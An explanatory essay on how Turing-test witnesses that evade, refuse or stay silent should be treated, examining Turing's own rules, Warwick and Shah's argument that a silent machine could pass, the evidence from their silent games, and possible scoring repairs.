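# Declining to Answer in the Turing Test: Silence, Intelligence and Honesty

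## The imitation game and the ways of not answering

In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with hidden witnesses and tries to tell the machine from the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Most writing on the test concerns what a machine would have to say to pass. This report is about witnesses that say nothing, or say that they would rather not answer.

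### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started with a game that has no machine in it. The players are a man, a woman and a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. They communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify them by their voices. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. If the judge asks how long his hair is, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can insist that she is the woman, but this helps little because the man can write the same thing.

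Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. Scholars still argue about how much the players' sexes matter to this second game. Most later versions leave the sexes out, including the restatement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. In that version, one witness is a person and the other is a machine. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the judge. Turing himself called the players who answer the questions "witnesses".

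In the paper's most quoted sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough to leave an average judge, after five minutes of questions, with at most a 70 per cent chance of "making the right identification". People dispute what he meant by a right identification and whether the 70 per cent is a pass mark at all. Both disputes matter a good deal when scoring a witness who keeps quiet.

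### One witness or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks to two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness at a time and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing also proposed this form, on BBC radio in 1952, with a jury in place of the single judge, and that he gave few further details.

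Researchers have used both forms. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, chose the two-party form because it is easier to run and the result does not depend on how human a second witness seems. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, used the same form for the largest test so far, an online game in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats with either a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it had been.

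In their next study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) went back to two witnesses, on a split screen. They argue that this form is harder for the machine, mainly because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, so the judge can't call both human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a Finnish-language test that makes the comparison even closer by sending each question to both witnesses and showing their answers side by side.

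| Test | Form | Time limit | Machine | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | two-party | 2 minutes | several language models | right in 60% of chats with a machine |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | two-party | 5 minutes | GPT-4 | "human" in 54% of chats with GPT-4, 67% of chats with people |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | three-party | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | machine taken for the human in 73% of games |
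| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | three-party | 15 minutes | GPT-5 | machine taken for the human in 59% of games |
| Temtsin and colleagues | three-party | none | GPT-4-Turbo | right in 36 of 37 games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | three-party | none | ChatGPT 5.2 | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |

The fifth row doesn't fit the others, and the model and its instructions seem to explain this better than time limits do. GPT-4-Turbo was an older system, and the experimenters told it to answer in formal language. Jones and Bergen told theirs to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and without that persona GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits helped the machines in other people's tests, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data, and GPT-5 still did well over 15 minutes.

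Researchers still run imitation games between humans too. Temtsin and colleagues also ran the man-and-woman game for comparison, and the judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues had people imitate a particular friend, with a third friend as judge, then gave the impersonator's role to a language model.

When a witness stops talking, a judge in a two-party test has nothing else to examine, but one in a three-party test has a second conversation, in which the human usually has a reason to keep talking. In the two-window version described in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), for instance, the judge and the human witness each earned a bonus if the verdict was correct.

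### A machine that takes the fifth

All of these experiments assume that the witnesses will talk. In *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, Warwick and Shah (2016) argued that a machine could pass the test by remaining silent, since a judge with no words to go on cannot identify it. They concluded that this exposes a serious flaw in the test. The title refers to the amendment to the United States Constitution under which nobody can be compelled to testify against themselves.

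Warwick and Shah had organised Turing tests, mostly in the three-party form, and in a few of them a machine had given no response. But they open their argument with an imaginary conversation, which is a more useful place to start because the witness in it fails to answer the same question in several different ways.

The conversation lasts five minutes. The judge says good day, and the witness returns the greeting with a smiley. The judge asks "How old are you?" and 21 seconds later the witness replies "That's a bit rude?" When the judge asks again, the witness writes that it is not going to answer and that whether it is old or young is irrelevant. The judge asks three more times, and each time the log has a blank where the reply should be.

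This judge is plausible. At the 2006 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, a journalist acting as judge typed "Is it safe?" four times in one short exchange.

Warwick and Shah ask the reader to imagine that the witness is a computer programmed with the personality of a middle-aged person who is touchy about their age. On that reading, the five replies form a single escalating refusal. But the replies differ from a judge's point of view, so they need separate names.

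"That's a bit rude?" is an evasion, a reply that avoids the question without admitting it. It is a borderline case, because objecting to a question is close to refusing to answer it. But the witness has not said that it won't give its age, and the judge can reasonably ask again. "How old do you think I am?" or a remark about the weather would be a clearer evasion. Judges notice evasions. One judge in the 2026 study by Jones and Bergen explained a verdict by saying that a witness "kept avoiding questions".

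The second reply is a spoken refusal, in which the witness says that it will not answer and, in this case, gives a reason. This withholds the age but still gives the judge a sentence whose tone, style and perhaps spelling mistakes provide some evidence. A human may also refuse to answer. In the 2024 test by Jones and Bergen, one human witness would not say where they grew up. The judge, who also complained of slow replies, declared the witness an AI with 100 per cent confidence.

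The next way of not answering is silence, which here means no reply at all, whatever the cause. The definition has to be this wide because the judge cannot see the cause. If the witness's connection had failed just after the spoken refusal, the judge would have asked three more times and seen the same three blanks. Silence caused by a technical fault rather than a choice is a breakdown. Warwick and Shah acknowledge that a missing reply may come from a fault in the communication system or in the witness, as well as from a human or machine that has decided not to respond.

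The earlier replies do not establish why the later ones are blank. They make it natural to read the blanks as sulking, and a judge who did so might well be right, but a cable could also have come loose during the quarrel.

### Silence on the judge's screen

Silence is also hard to recognise while it happens. People take time to type, and designers build similar delays into their machines so that instant replies don't reveal them as machines. Turing's specimen witness pauses for about 30 seconds before giving the sum of two numbers. In the imaginary conversation, the witness takes 25 seconds to refuse in words, and one of the later blanks is timestamped exactly 25 seconds after the question. Until the game ends, a judge who sees no reply may be waiting for a slow answer.

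The rules of the chat affect whether a judge can repeat an unanswered question. Temtsin and colleagues made every player wait for a reply before writing again, as did Jannai and colleagues. Under that rule, a witness that stopped replying would have prevented the judge from writing, so the judge could not have asked for the age a fourth time unless an empty reply counted as a message.

Organisers are better placed than judges to find the cause of a silence because they can inspect the equipment. Temtsin and colleagues discarded two trials because of trouble with OpenAI's servers. But organisers can still be unsure of the cause. Warwick and Shah first write that "we suspect" the silences in their own records were generally the result of a machine or communications failure, then later in the paper attribute them to technical problems without the hedge.

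It is also hard to say when a machine has chosen not to answer. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai and colleagues instructed one character to refuse factual questions and another to rudely tell the user to use Google. They also programmed some bots to leave the chat abruptly when "offended" or when the conversation became repetitive. If a user asked such a bot its age five times, it might have left, and the software would have been working as intended. This does not show that the bot decided the question was rude, because a designer had decided beforehand that bots should sometimes leave. The judge cannot see this difference, just as they cannot tell a deliberate silence from a technical fault. The difference matters only when someone wants to credit the machine with good judgement for keeping quiet.

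A witness that will not give its age therefore raises several separate questions. One is whether the rules of the game permit a witness to decline at all. If they do, another is how to score a judge who is still unsure after the five minutes. A third is whether a refusal is any evidence of who, or what, is refusing. Warwick and Shah suggest that a truly intelligent machine might be one that knows when to be silent, but an unplugged computer would be just as silent, and it is not obvious what could distinguish the two. Their title borrows a legal protection for persons, which leaves open whether a machine could claim anything like it. Refusal also bears on honesty, because the machine has to pass itself off as human in the game, and one that declines to state its age has at least not made one up.

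## Whether Turing's rules allow a refusal

Turing allows a witness to refuse a question in words and to take its time over a reply. He never allows a witness to stay silent for the whole game, but he also sets no deadline or penalty that would rule this out. He did not write a list of rules, so the evidence comes from scattered remarks, some made for other purposes, in the 1950 paper and two radio broadcasts.

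### "A must answer"

Turing comes closest to stating a rule about answering when he describes the man-and-woman game. After the judge asks X about hair length, Turing writes, "Now suppose X is actually A, then A must answer." A is the man, who may lie about his haircut, so he must reply but doesn't have to tell the truth.

Turing's phrase "A must answer" may not be a rule against refusing. The judge puts the question to X without knowing who X is, so Turing has to tell the reader which player will respond. He could just mean that the question falls to A rather than B. Even so, he assumed that somebody would answer.

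The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the duty more generally, for the game with a machine: whichever of the two witnesses is X "must answer questions that are addressed to X". It makes sense to apply the duty to both, because if only the machine had to answer, a judge who got no reply would know that the witness was human.

### The sonnet

Shortly afterwards Turing gave some specimen questions and answers. In the first, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The witness refuses in words and gives a reason. Turing used the exchange to illustrate the merits of the question-and-answer method, and did not suggest that the witness had done anything irregular.

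The refusal is compatible with "A must answer" if answering means replying. Even without a sonnet, the judge gets two sentences with a recognisable tone and a claim about the witness's past to follow up, neither of which silence would have provided.

Turing's remark that the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations" doesn't explain why the witness may decline to write a poem. It might seem to support another way of reconciling the two passages, in which a witness may turn down tasks but must answer questions, such as one about its hair. But Turing was talking about witnesses who brag about their charms, strength or heroism, which can't be shown over a teleprinter, whereas a sonnet can be typed. In the specimens that follow, the witness does a sum and solves a chess problem when asked, and later in the paper Turing imagines a machine that writes sonnets.

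Turing's assumption about strategy explains the refusal better. He conceded that a machine might do best by something other than imitating a man, but he thought this unlikely to matter much and declined to investigate "the theory of the game". He assumed that the best strategy is to try to give "answers that would naturally be given by a man". Most people would decline if a stranger asked them for a sonnet about a bridge, so a machine that declines is playing well. By the same assumption, leaving every question blank is a poor strategy, because few people would naturally do that. But the assumption is only about what works, so a machine that ignored it would be playing badly, not breaking a rule.

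There is also reason not to treat the sonnet exchange as a considered ruling, because the witness's cheerful admission that it never could write poetry is probably partly a joke at Geoffrey Jefferson's expense. Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, recounts that Turing replied in *The Times* that he would not draw the line even at sonnets.

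The witness pauses before answering the next two specimen questions. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it waits about 30 seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not remark on the error there, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. On the chess problem, the witness waits 15 seconds and then announces mate.

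### The oral examination

Turing answered Jefferson directly later in the paper. He pointed out that examiners already use a version of the game without player B, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imaginary example, the witness has written a sonnet that includes Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the witness says "I don't think you're serious" and explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

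In this last reply, the witness first complains about the question, as if to refuse it, but then answers. Turing thought that if a machine's answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, Jefferson would not call it "an easy contrivance". He took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

Warwick and Shah treat this passage as a requirement when they write that the machine "must provide" satisfactory and sustained answers to any question, but Turing was describing what would impress a sceptic. Shah (2016), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, an interview about a book she wrote with Warwick, stays closer to Turing when she says he felt that a machine able to answer any question in this manner would be no easy contrivance. A silent machine does not break a rule by failing to impress Jefferson, but it does not show what Turing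 wanted the conversation to bring out. Similarly, a candidate in a viva can decline one question and still do well, but an examiner cannot assess a candidate who says nothing.

Turing still had this model in mind in a 1951 radio talk, where he described "something like a viva-voce examination" with the questions and answers typed. The philosopher Jack Copeland included the talk in *The Essential Turing* (2004), his edition of Turing's writings.

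### Law courts and tricks

In the 1952 BBC discussion with Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman, Turing said that the machine must pass itself off as a man "by answering questions put to it", and that it must fool a considerable proportion of a jury. Warwick and Shah quote the same sentence near the start of their paper, although it requires the machine to pretend by answering.

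Braithwaite wanted to know whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast. Turing said he could ask it anything, and that the questions didn't even have to be questions, any more than they are in a law court. A juror could say, "I put it to you that you are only pretending to be a man".

Turing used the law court comparison to widen what the jury may say. He did not say which of a witness's duties or privileges the machine would have. The title that Warwick and Shah chose makes it easy to read too much into the comparison. The accusation's lack of a question mark also does not help the case for a silent machine, because barristers put claims to witnesses in this way so that they will accept or deny them.

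Turing also allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man, such as making spelling mistakes or "waiting a bit before giving the answer". He did not mention total silence, but "all sorts" leaves room for other tricks. However, the wait he described comes before an answer, and a machine that sends nothing hides what it is without making itself seem more like a man.

Some scholars describe the machine's freedom more broadly. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, writes that the computer may do "everything possible" to make the judge choose wrongly, and Copeland uses the same phrase in his introduction to the 1950 paper. Taken literally, this includes keeping quiet, but the machine replies in both of Copeland's examples. In one it answers "No" when the judge asks whether it is a computer, and in the other it pauses for a long time before giving a plausible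 wrong answer to a multiplication. Turing himself said only that A's object is to cause a wrong identification, which does not imply that A may use any means to do so.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, takes a much stricter view. He argues that Turing did not encourage crude deception, and that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing, discussing how to educate a learning machine, said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to choose the machine's experiences so that they automatically produced a structure planned in advance. By this standard, a machine programmed to stay silent would not qualify.

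This is too strict as an account of the 1950 paper. Turing described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that gets its sums wrong on purpose, with mistakes "calculated to confuse the interrogator". He seems to have had no objection to such tricks. But the machine using them can hold a conversation and is adjusting how it comes across, whereas silence would work equally well for a machine that couldn't converse at all.

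### Whether the duty reaches the machine

The objection that Turing wrote "must answer" about a man in a parlour game is weak. Turing gave the machine "the part of A in this game", and a player who takes over a part would normally take over its duties too. The dispute over the players' sexes makes no difference, because the machine has A's part on both readings that Proudfoot describes.

A more serious doubt is whether Turing was laying down rules at all. Gonçalves counts four pairings of players in the 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. He argues that Turing varied the conditions deliberately, because he was conducting a thought experiment and did not need a fixed design. If that is right, "must answer" is a detail of one version and should not be treated as a binding rule. But the expectation of answers also appears in the specimens,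 the viva and both broadcasts.

Turing also considered a machine that never replies to a particular question. He wrote that, because of results in mathematical logic, including his own, any digital computer set up to answer questions as in the imitation game will answer some wrongly or "fail to give an answer at all however much time is allowed". These are yes-or-no questions, typically about what another machine of a given description would do. He treated both outcomes as failures that a critic could hold against the machine, and defended it by observing that people often give wrong answers too. He did not suggest that the machine might choose to say nothing. Warwick and Shah also cite his 1947 plea for "fair play" for machines, but there he was asking for tolerance of wrong answers, which he offered as an alternative to silence.

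### No time limit

Warwick and Shah have a better argument, which is that Turing never set a time limit for people or machines to respond, so a witness should have as long as it wants. The premise is correct. The five minutes in Turing's famous prediction are for the whole conversation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats even that figure as adjustable. Warwick and Shah are arguing against a possible change to the test that would void any conversation in which a witness was silent for more than 15 or 20 seconds. They could have added that the witness in Turing's own sample dialogue would have broken this rule, because it takes 30 seconds to do a sum.

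The lack of a deadline doesn't mean that a witness is free never to reply. Newman, at least, thought that speed mattered. In the 1952 discussion he said that, if he had understood the test properly, the jury had to go by correct answers "found reasonably quickly", and the transcript does not show Turing correcting him. Later Newman complained that a chess program which needed thousands of millions of years to find the best move had not really solved the problem. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor". Neither man gave a time limit, but both were talking about answers that are eventually given.

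One awkward effect of the missing deadline is that no one can say during the game that a silent witness has broken its duty, because it may still be working on a reply. No one can be sure the question has gone unanswered until the game is over.

A witness that replied "I'd rather not say" to every question would literally meet the requirement that it "must answer". Its answers would be poor and it would probably do badly, but Turing wrote nothing that disqualifies it. Warwick and Shah raise a mixed case, in which a machine invokes the Fifth Amendment in its first reply and then stays silent. That reply answers the judge's first message, but it is debatable whether it also answers the later ones. A judge might reasonably take it to cover them all, as they would if a person had said it.

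Turing did not say whether a witness that fails to answer loses, voids the game, or is judged as usual. Warwick and Shah accept that he "specifically created the necessity" for the machine to converse. Their case for the silent machine rests on his having set no penalty for silence.

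## The argument that a silent machine would pass

Warwick and Shah do not number the steps of their argument, but it has four premises:

1. A judge who gets no reply cannot say that the witness is a machine.
2. A verdict of "unsure" is not a right identification.
3. A machine passes if judges miss the right identification in at least 30 per cent of its tests.
4. A machine that passes must be regarded as thinking.

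If all four are true, a machine that never replies can receive enough undecided verdicts to pass, and we must then regard it as thinking. A stone never replies either, so Warwick and Shah write that if silence is a sign of thought, "we must necessarily agree that stones and rocks think". They conclude that the test has a serious flaw.

They give the machine a point whenever a judge decides it is human or is unsure, and it needs three points in every ten games to pass. They say a silent program would be easy to write, and that one could even take the computer away. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, a companion paper published ten days earlier, Warwick and Shah (2015) add that if a switched-off computer counted as intelligent, switching it on would lower its intelligence.

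The argument is a reductio ad absurdum. Its premises lead to a conclusion that nobody accepts, so at least one of them must be false, but the argument doesn't show which. Two premises concern scoring, and scholars can dispute both the treatment of "unsure" and the 30 per cent pass mark. The other two concern how silence affects a judge and what a pass would prove.

### The silent games

The evidence comes from three-party tests that Warwick and Shah organised. The judges knew that one witness was human and the other a machine, and marked each separately as human, machine or unsure.

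On 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a program called Cleverbot sent nothing throughout a five-minute game. The judge said good day, asked whether no response was an answer, and wondered if the language was wrong. After typing "silence is golden", "shhh" and finally "you make great conversation", the judge gave a verdict of unsure.

The other games took place at the University of Reading on 12 October 2008. A program called Brother Jerome played 12 games there and was marked "unsure" in four of them (33 per cent). Warwick and Shah print three of those four.

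| Game | Messages from the judge | What the machine sent | Judge's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, 2014 | 6 | nothing | none reported |
| Brother Jerome, first judge | 6 | two short messages and two blanks | "test failed technical issues" |
| Brother Jerome, second judge | 3 | three blanks | none |
| Brother Jerome, third judge | 5 | a full stop, "Tell me more..." and three blanks | "I don't get enough replied information" |

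Only two of these games were wholly silent. In the first Reading game, the program Brother Jerome wrote that it was "just messing with your head". When the judge later asked how its day had been so far, it took nearly four minutes to reply "So far but no further?" The log has a stray backslash before each apostrophe in the program's first message, a common symptom of a programming error. If the backslashes reached the judge's screen, he had a better clue than most judges get. The judge, a Microsoft consultant and the most accurate in the series, still gave a verdict of unsure.

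The timestamps fit the technical problems that Warwick and Shah blame for these silences. In the second Reading game, each blank came 31 or 32 seconds after the judge's message. In the third, "Tell me more..." and two of the blanks came after almost the same delay. Brother Jerome was probably running normally and sending replies whose text was lost in transmission.

The judges suspected a technical fault. The second Reading judge asked the witness whether it was "having computer trouble", and the third complained of receiving a blank line. When a judge thinks the equipment has failed, a verdict of "unsure" may just mean that the game didn't really take place. It is weak evidence of how judges would treat a witness that they believed was working and keeping quiet.

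The numbers are small too. If we leave out the game that the judge himself reported as a failed test, Brother Jerome has three undecided verdicts in 11 games, or 27 per cent, and misses the pass mark. Warwick and Shah say it would be "churlish" to suggest that the program passed, but add that by a rigorous reading of the test "that is exactly what happened". The Cleverbot game is even weaker evidence. According to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, the 2014 event had 150 tests and five machines. If the machines had equal shares, each played 30 games, and one silent game would be about 3 per cent of Cleverbot's total. Warwick and Shah describe no machine that stayed silent through a whole series.

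They do mention that Cleverbot and Brother Jerome were the weakest conversationalists at their respective events. This makes the strategy look more practical, because a program whose sentences usually reveal it as a machine loses little by staying silent.

### Whether a judge can call a silent witness a machine

The judge in the Cleverbot game had a fluent exchange with the second witness and correctly marked it as human. Since exactly one of the two was human, the silent witness had to be the machine. Warwick and Shah accept that a judge can reason this way, and they call it the only point against a strategy of silence. But this judge "remained firm" on "unsure" for the silent witness, despite having been told how the game was set up.

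So the premise is false, because the judge could have said "machine". It is more plausible as a prediction that judges will not say it, and the companion paper gives that prediction some support. In one game from 2014, a judge correctly marked the program Ultra Hal as a machine but was unsure about the human beside it, though the judge could have made the same deduction. Another judge marked both the program Eugene Goostman and its human rival as human. Warwick and Shah say that verdicts other than one human and one machine are frequent. No witness was silent in either game, so the habit does not depend on silence. Judges seem to treat the two boxes on the score sheet as separate questions. They could not do this if the sheet asked only which witness was the machine.

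Warwick and Shah also claim that the judges in the silent games were not swayed by the parallel conversation. But they report the verdict on the human witness only for the Cleverbot game. If the Reading judges were also unsure about the human, they had no basis for deducing what Brother Jerome was from the other conversation, so their verdicts on Brother Jerome do not show that they ignored it.

Reasoning by elimination can also help a silent machine, because judges sometimes take the human for a machine. In another of the 2014 games, a human witness twice said they didn't know their own name. The judge marked this person as a machine and the program JFred as a human. Warwick told Live Science in 2016 that a machine facing such a rival would win by default if it stayed silent. But it would win only if the judge reasoned by elimination, which Warwick and Shah otherwise expect judges not to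 do. A judge who does reason this way will catch the silent machine whenever they recognise the human.

The premise is more plausible for a two-party test, because there is no second witness. Warwick and Shah say that their argument covers both forms, although every silent game they print had three parties. Even with a single witness, "cannot" is too strong. They write that the judge can't "definitely" or "confidently" identify a machine, but a verdict doesn't have to be certain. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, asked each judge for a verdict and a level of confidence in it. A judge facing a blank screen could answer "machine" with 55 per cent confidence. Whether that would be a sensible guess depends on how often humans and machines go silent.

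A weaker claim still holds. If the score sheet has an "unsure" option, some judges will choose it for a silent witness, even when they could work out the answer. This may be enough for Warwick and Shah, because under their scoring the machine needs only three such judges in ten to pass.

### What a pass would prove

Warwick and Shah write that "many" people conclude that a machine which passes must be regarded as thinking, but they do not assert this themselves. The conclusion has some basis in Turing's paper. After introducing the machine's version of the game, Turing wrote, in a passage that Gonçalves quotes, that these new questions "replace our original, 'Can machines think?'" If the game replaces that question, it is natural to conclude that a machine which wins can think.

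In the companion paper, Warwick and Shah take the more modest view that the test measures how well a machine communicates and that passing it does not show human-level intelligence. A silent pass is no better by this standard, since the machine hasn't communicated anything.

The American philosopher James Moor offered a way to keep the link between passing and thinking without counting stones as thinkers. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) defended the test as an inductive test and denied that it is an operational definition of thinking. Under an operational definition, thinking just means passing the test, so any pass would settle the matter, however the machine achieved it. On an inductive view, the machine's performance is evidence of intelligence, which can be strong or weak and which later evidence can outweigh. Proudfoot quotes Moor as saying that if a machine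 passed "a rigorous Turing test", we would have "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". A blank transcript contains no performance from which to infer intelligence.

A stone produces a blank transcript every time, so the probability of a blank transcript given a stone is 1. The probability given a thinking machine can't be higher than 1, and is presumably much lower, because a thinking machine would often have something to say. By Bayes' rule, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. A blank transcript therefore never favours a thinking machine over a stone, however many judges marked the witness as unsure.

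A drawback of this defence is that nothing can be concluded from the score alone. Two machines could score 33 per cent, one with good conversation and the other with none, and somebody would have to read the transcripts to see the difference. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, called Moor's position a "drastically limited view" of the test. Warwick and Shah could fairly reply that if the percentage needs this much interpretation, it does not prove thought, which was their point.

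Jones and Bergen faced a related problem, because a machine in their tests would do as well as a human if the judges guessed at random. To rule this out, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The judges picked ELIZA as the human in only 23 per cent of its games, which showed that they could tell a human from a weak machine. Judges cannot make that distinction when a witness is silent, because they have no answers to assess. A high rate of undecided verdicts then reflects the lack of evidence and reveals little about the machine.

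Proudfoot rejects Moor's reading, but the silent machine fails on hers too. She objects that Moor treats intelligence as a hidden property of the machine, for which the game supplies evidence. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", one that depends partly on how observers respond. On her reading, a machine does well when the judge is fooled into imagining an intelligent human being, and a judge who writes "unsure" has not been fooled. Turing also said in the report that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can predict and account for, or which seems to follow hardly any plan. The behaviour of a machine that never replies is very easy to predict.

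The stone is a problem for anyone who treats a certain percentage of missed identifications as proof of thought, and people do announce passes based on a percentage. It isn't a problem for Moor or Proudfoot, who disagree about a good deal but both deny that Turing was defining intelligence.

### An older joke

Warwick and Shah call silence a "major loophole" and say nobody had pointed it out before. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, had made a very similar point as a joke more than forty years earlier.

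His target was PARRY, a program by Kenneth Colby that simulated a patient with paranoia. In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. Shieber explains that critics attributed this result to the choice of patient. People with paranoia often ignore questions or reply with something irrelevant, so the program's failures looked like symptoms.

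In July 1974, Weizenbaum published a letter in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* announcing a model of infantile autism. Shieber quotes the letter at some length. Weizenbaum wrote that the program responds just as an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all", and has the advantage of running on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but the typewriter is plainly a forerunner of the switched-off computer. Michael Arbib disagreed with the letter in the September issue, and Weizenbaum replied.

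The two arguments differ slightly. Weizenbaum's typewriter passes because the patients it imitates are supposed to be silent too, so its silence counts as an accurate imitation. Warwick and Shah's machine can pass without resembling anyone, because the judge can't decide and the scoring counts indecision as a failure to identify the machine. This use of the undecided verdict seems to be their own contribution, but the idea that a disconnected device could pass by not responding is older.

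Their imaginary witness who is touchy about its age is closer to PARRY. Shieber uses the name "PARRY's finesse" for the trick of choosing a character whose personality excuses the program's failures. He found it again at the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, where the organisers restricted each conversation to one topic. Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" for his program, so even its nonsense was on topic. Five of the ten judges ranked it as human, and it won. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and deserved the prize for it. A bad-tempered character could excuse silence in the same way, at least if the witness first says enough to establish its temper.

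Scholars do not seem to have published replies to the 2016 paper, but journalists covered it. Alphr's *Researchers find cunning loophole to help dumb AI pass the Turing Test* added a radish and a slice of ham to the list of things that could pass, and called the point good but "slightly facetious". Hector Levesque, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who had not worked on the paper, told Live Science that most people recognise that the test measures whether you can fool an interrogator. He said it was "not too surprising" to find ways of doing so that have little to do with intelligence.

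Levesque was right that the result is unsurprising, but "fooling" is the wrong word, because nobody in these games came to believe that Cleverbot was human. Warwick and Shah themselves write that the third Reading judge "was not fooled" and had too little information.

Levesque's remedy was a different kind of test, made up of Winograd schemas, which are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. These are questions with clearly correct answers that require some understanding of the situation. In one, a trophy would not fit in a brown suitcase because it was too big, and the machine must say what was too big. A silent machine would get no marks, because the examiner gives marks only for right answers and cannot return a verdict of "unsure". But the examiner also loses the open conversation in which Turing's judges could ask about anything.

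### Repairs to the test

Warwick and Shah consider some smaller repairs and reject them. One would void any game with a silence longer than 15 or 20 seconds. They object that the rule would have to apply to the human witnesses too, who would then need instructions to reply quickly. People who follow such instructions behave more mechanically, which makes them easier for a machine to imitate. The organisers would also have to monitor key presses to avoid cutting off someone who was typing a long sentence, because in Warwick and Shah's tests the judge saw a message only after the witness pressed the return key. A machine could still evade the rule by typing letters and deleting them, or by sending a single full stop, as Brother Jerome did.

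Warwick and Shah are right about this limit, and their transcripts show it better than their argument does. In the 2014 games they print, one human witness took 51 seconds to say that they liked living in London. Another took 55 seconds to reply that they didn't know about something that was "a long time ago". A 20-second rule would have voided both games, though both witnesses were human and answered.

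The worry that asking for replies would make people behave mechanically is weaker. Human witnesses already follow rules that nobody follows in ordinary conversation. In Jones and Bergen's tests, players could send only one message at a time, with a limit of 300 characters. A request to reply within, say, two minutes would hardly make people mechanical, because it doesn't tell them what to write. A witness could still get around it by sending full stops, but that would at least give the judge something odd to interpret.

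Another repair is to void silent games without setting a limit on individual replies. Warwick and Shah call this unscientific because it discards results just for being unwelcome. That objection would be good if organisers discarded games after seeing the verdicts, but it does not apply if they fix the rule in advance and follow it whatever the verdict. For example, they could announce that a game counts only if each witness has sent at least two messages. A machine that never replied would then have no valid games, so it would neither pass nor fail.

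Voiding has two drawbacks that Warwick and Shah don't mention. If the rule allowed a game to be voided partway through, a machine that could tell when a game was going badly might fall silent to cancel it. Under a two-message rule, it could do this only before sending its second message. The other drawback is that removing witnesses can change what the remaining judges know. At the 1991 Loebner contest, faulty computers forced the organisers to start with two human witnesses instead of the planned four. They had told the judges to expect at least two humans. Shieber points out that a judge who followed this instruction could no longer mistake a human for a machine without also mistaking a machine for a human, and he thinks this might explain one or two of the errors.

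When a breakdown causes the silence, the simplest remedy is to fix the equipment and play the game again. This would have dealt with every silent game that Warwick and Shah print, since all of them came from technical faults. But a working machine programmed to keep quiet would be silent in the replay too. The organisers would then know that the silence was deliberate and would have to decide how to judge it.

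Warwick and Shah suggest that, "in the worst case", organisers could automatically record every silent game as "unsure". They would still prefer to leave the verdict to the judge, and they are right, because an automatic "unsure" would overrule a judge who had correctly identified the silent witness as the machine. Under their scoring, it would also give the machine a point for every game in which it said nothing.

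## How a refusal could be scored

In Turing's 1950 game, the judge must end by saying either "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse, with no option to be undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the same two verdicts in its version with a person and a machine. The silent machine gets nearly all its points from undecided verdicts, so whether it passes depends on the undecided option that Warwick and Shah added to the score sheet.

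### "Unsure" and the right identification

Warwick and Shah reply that Turing's famous sentence is about the judge's chance of making "the right identification", so they count anything else, including "unsure", as wrong. Another passage in the 1950 paper gives them some support. Turing imagines running the experiment with several judges and compiling statistics on "how often the right identification was given", which also counts only correct verdicts.

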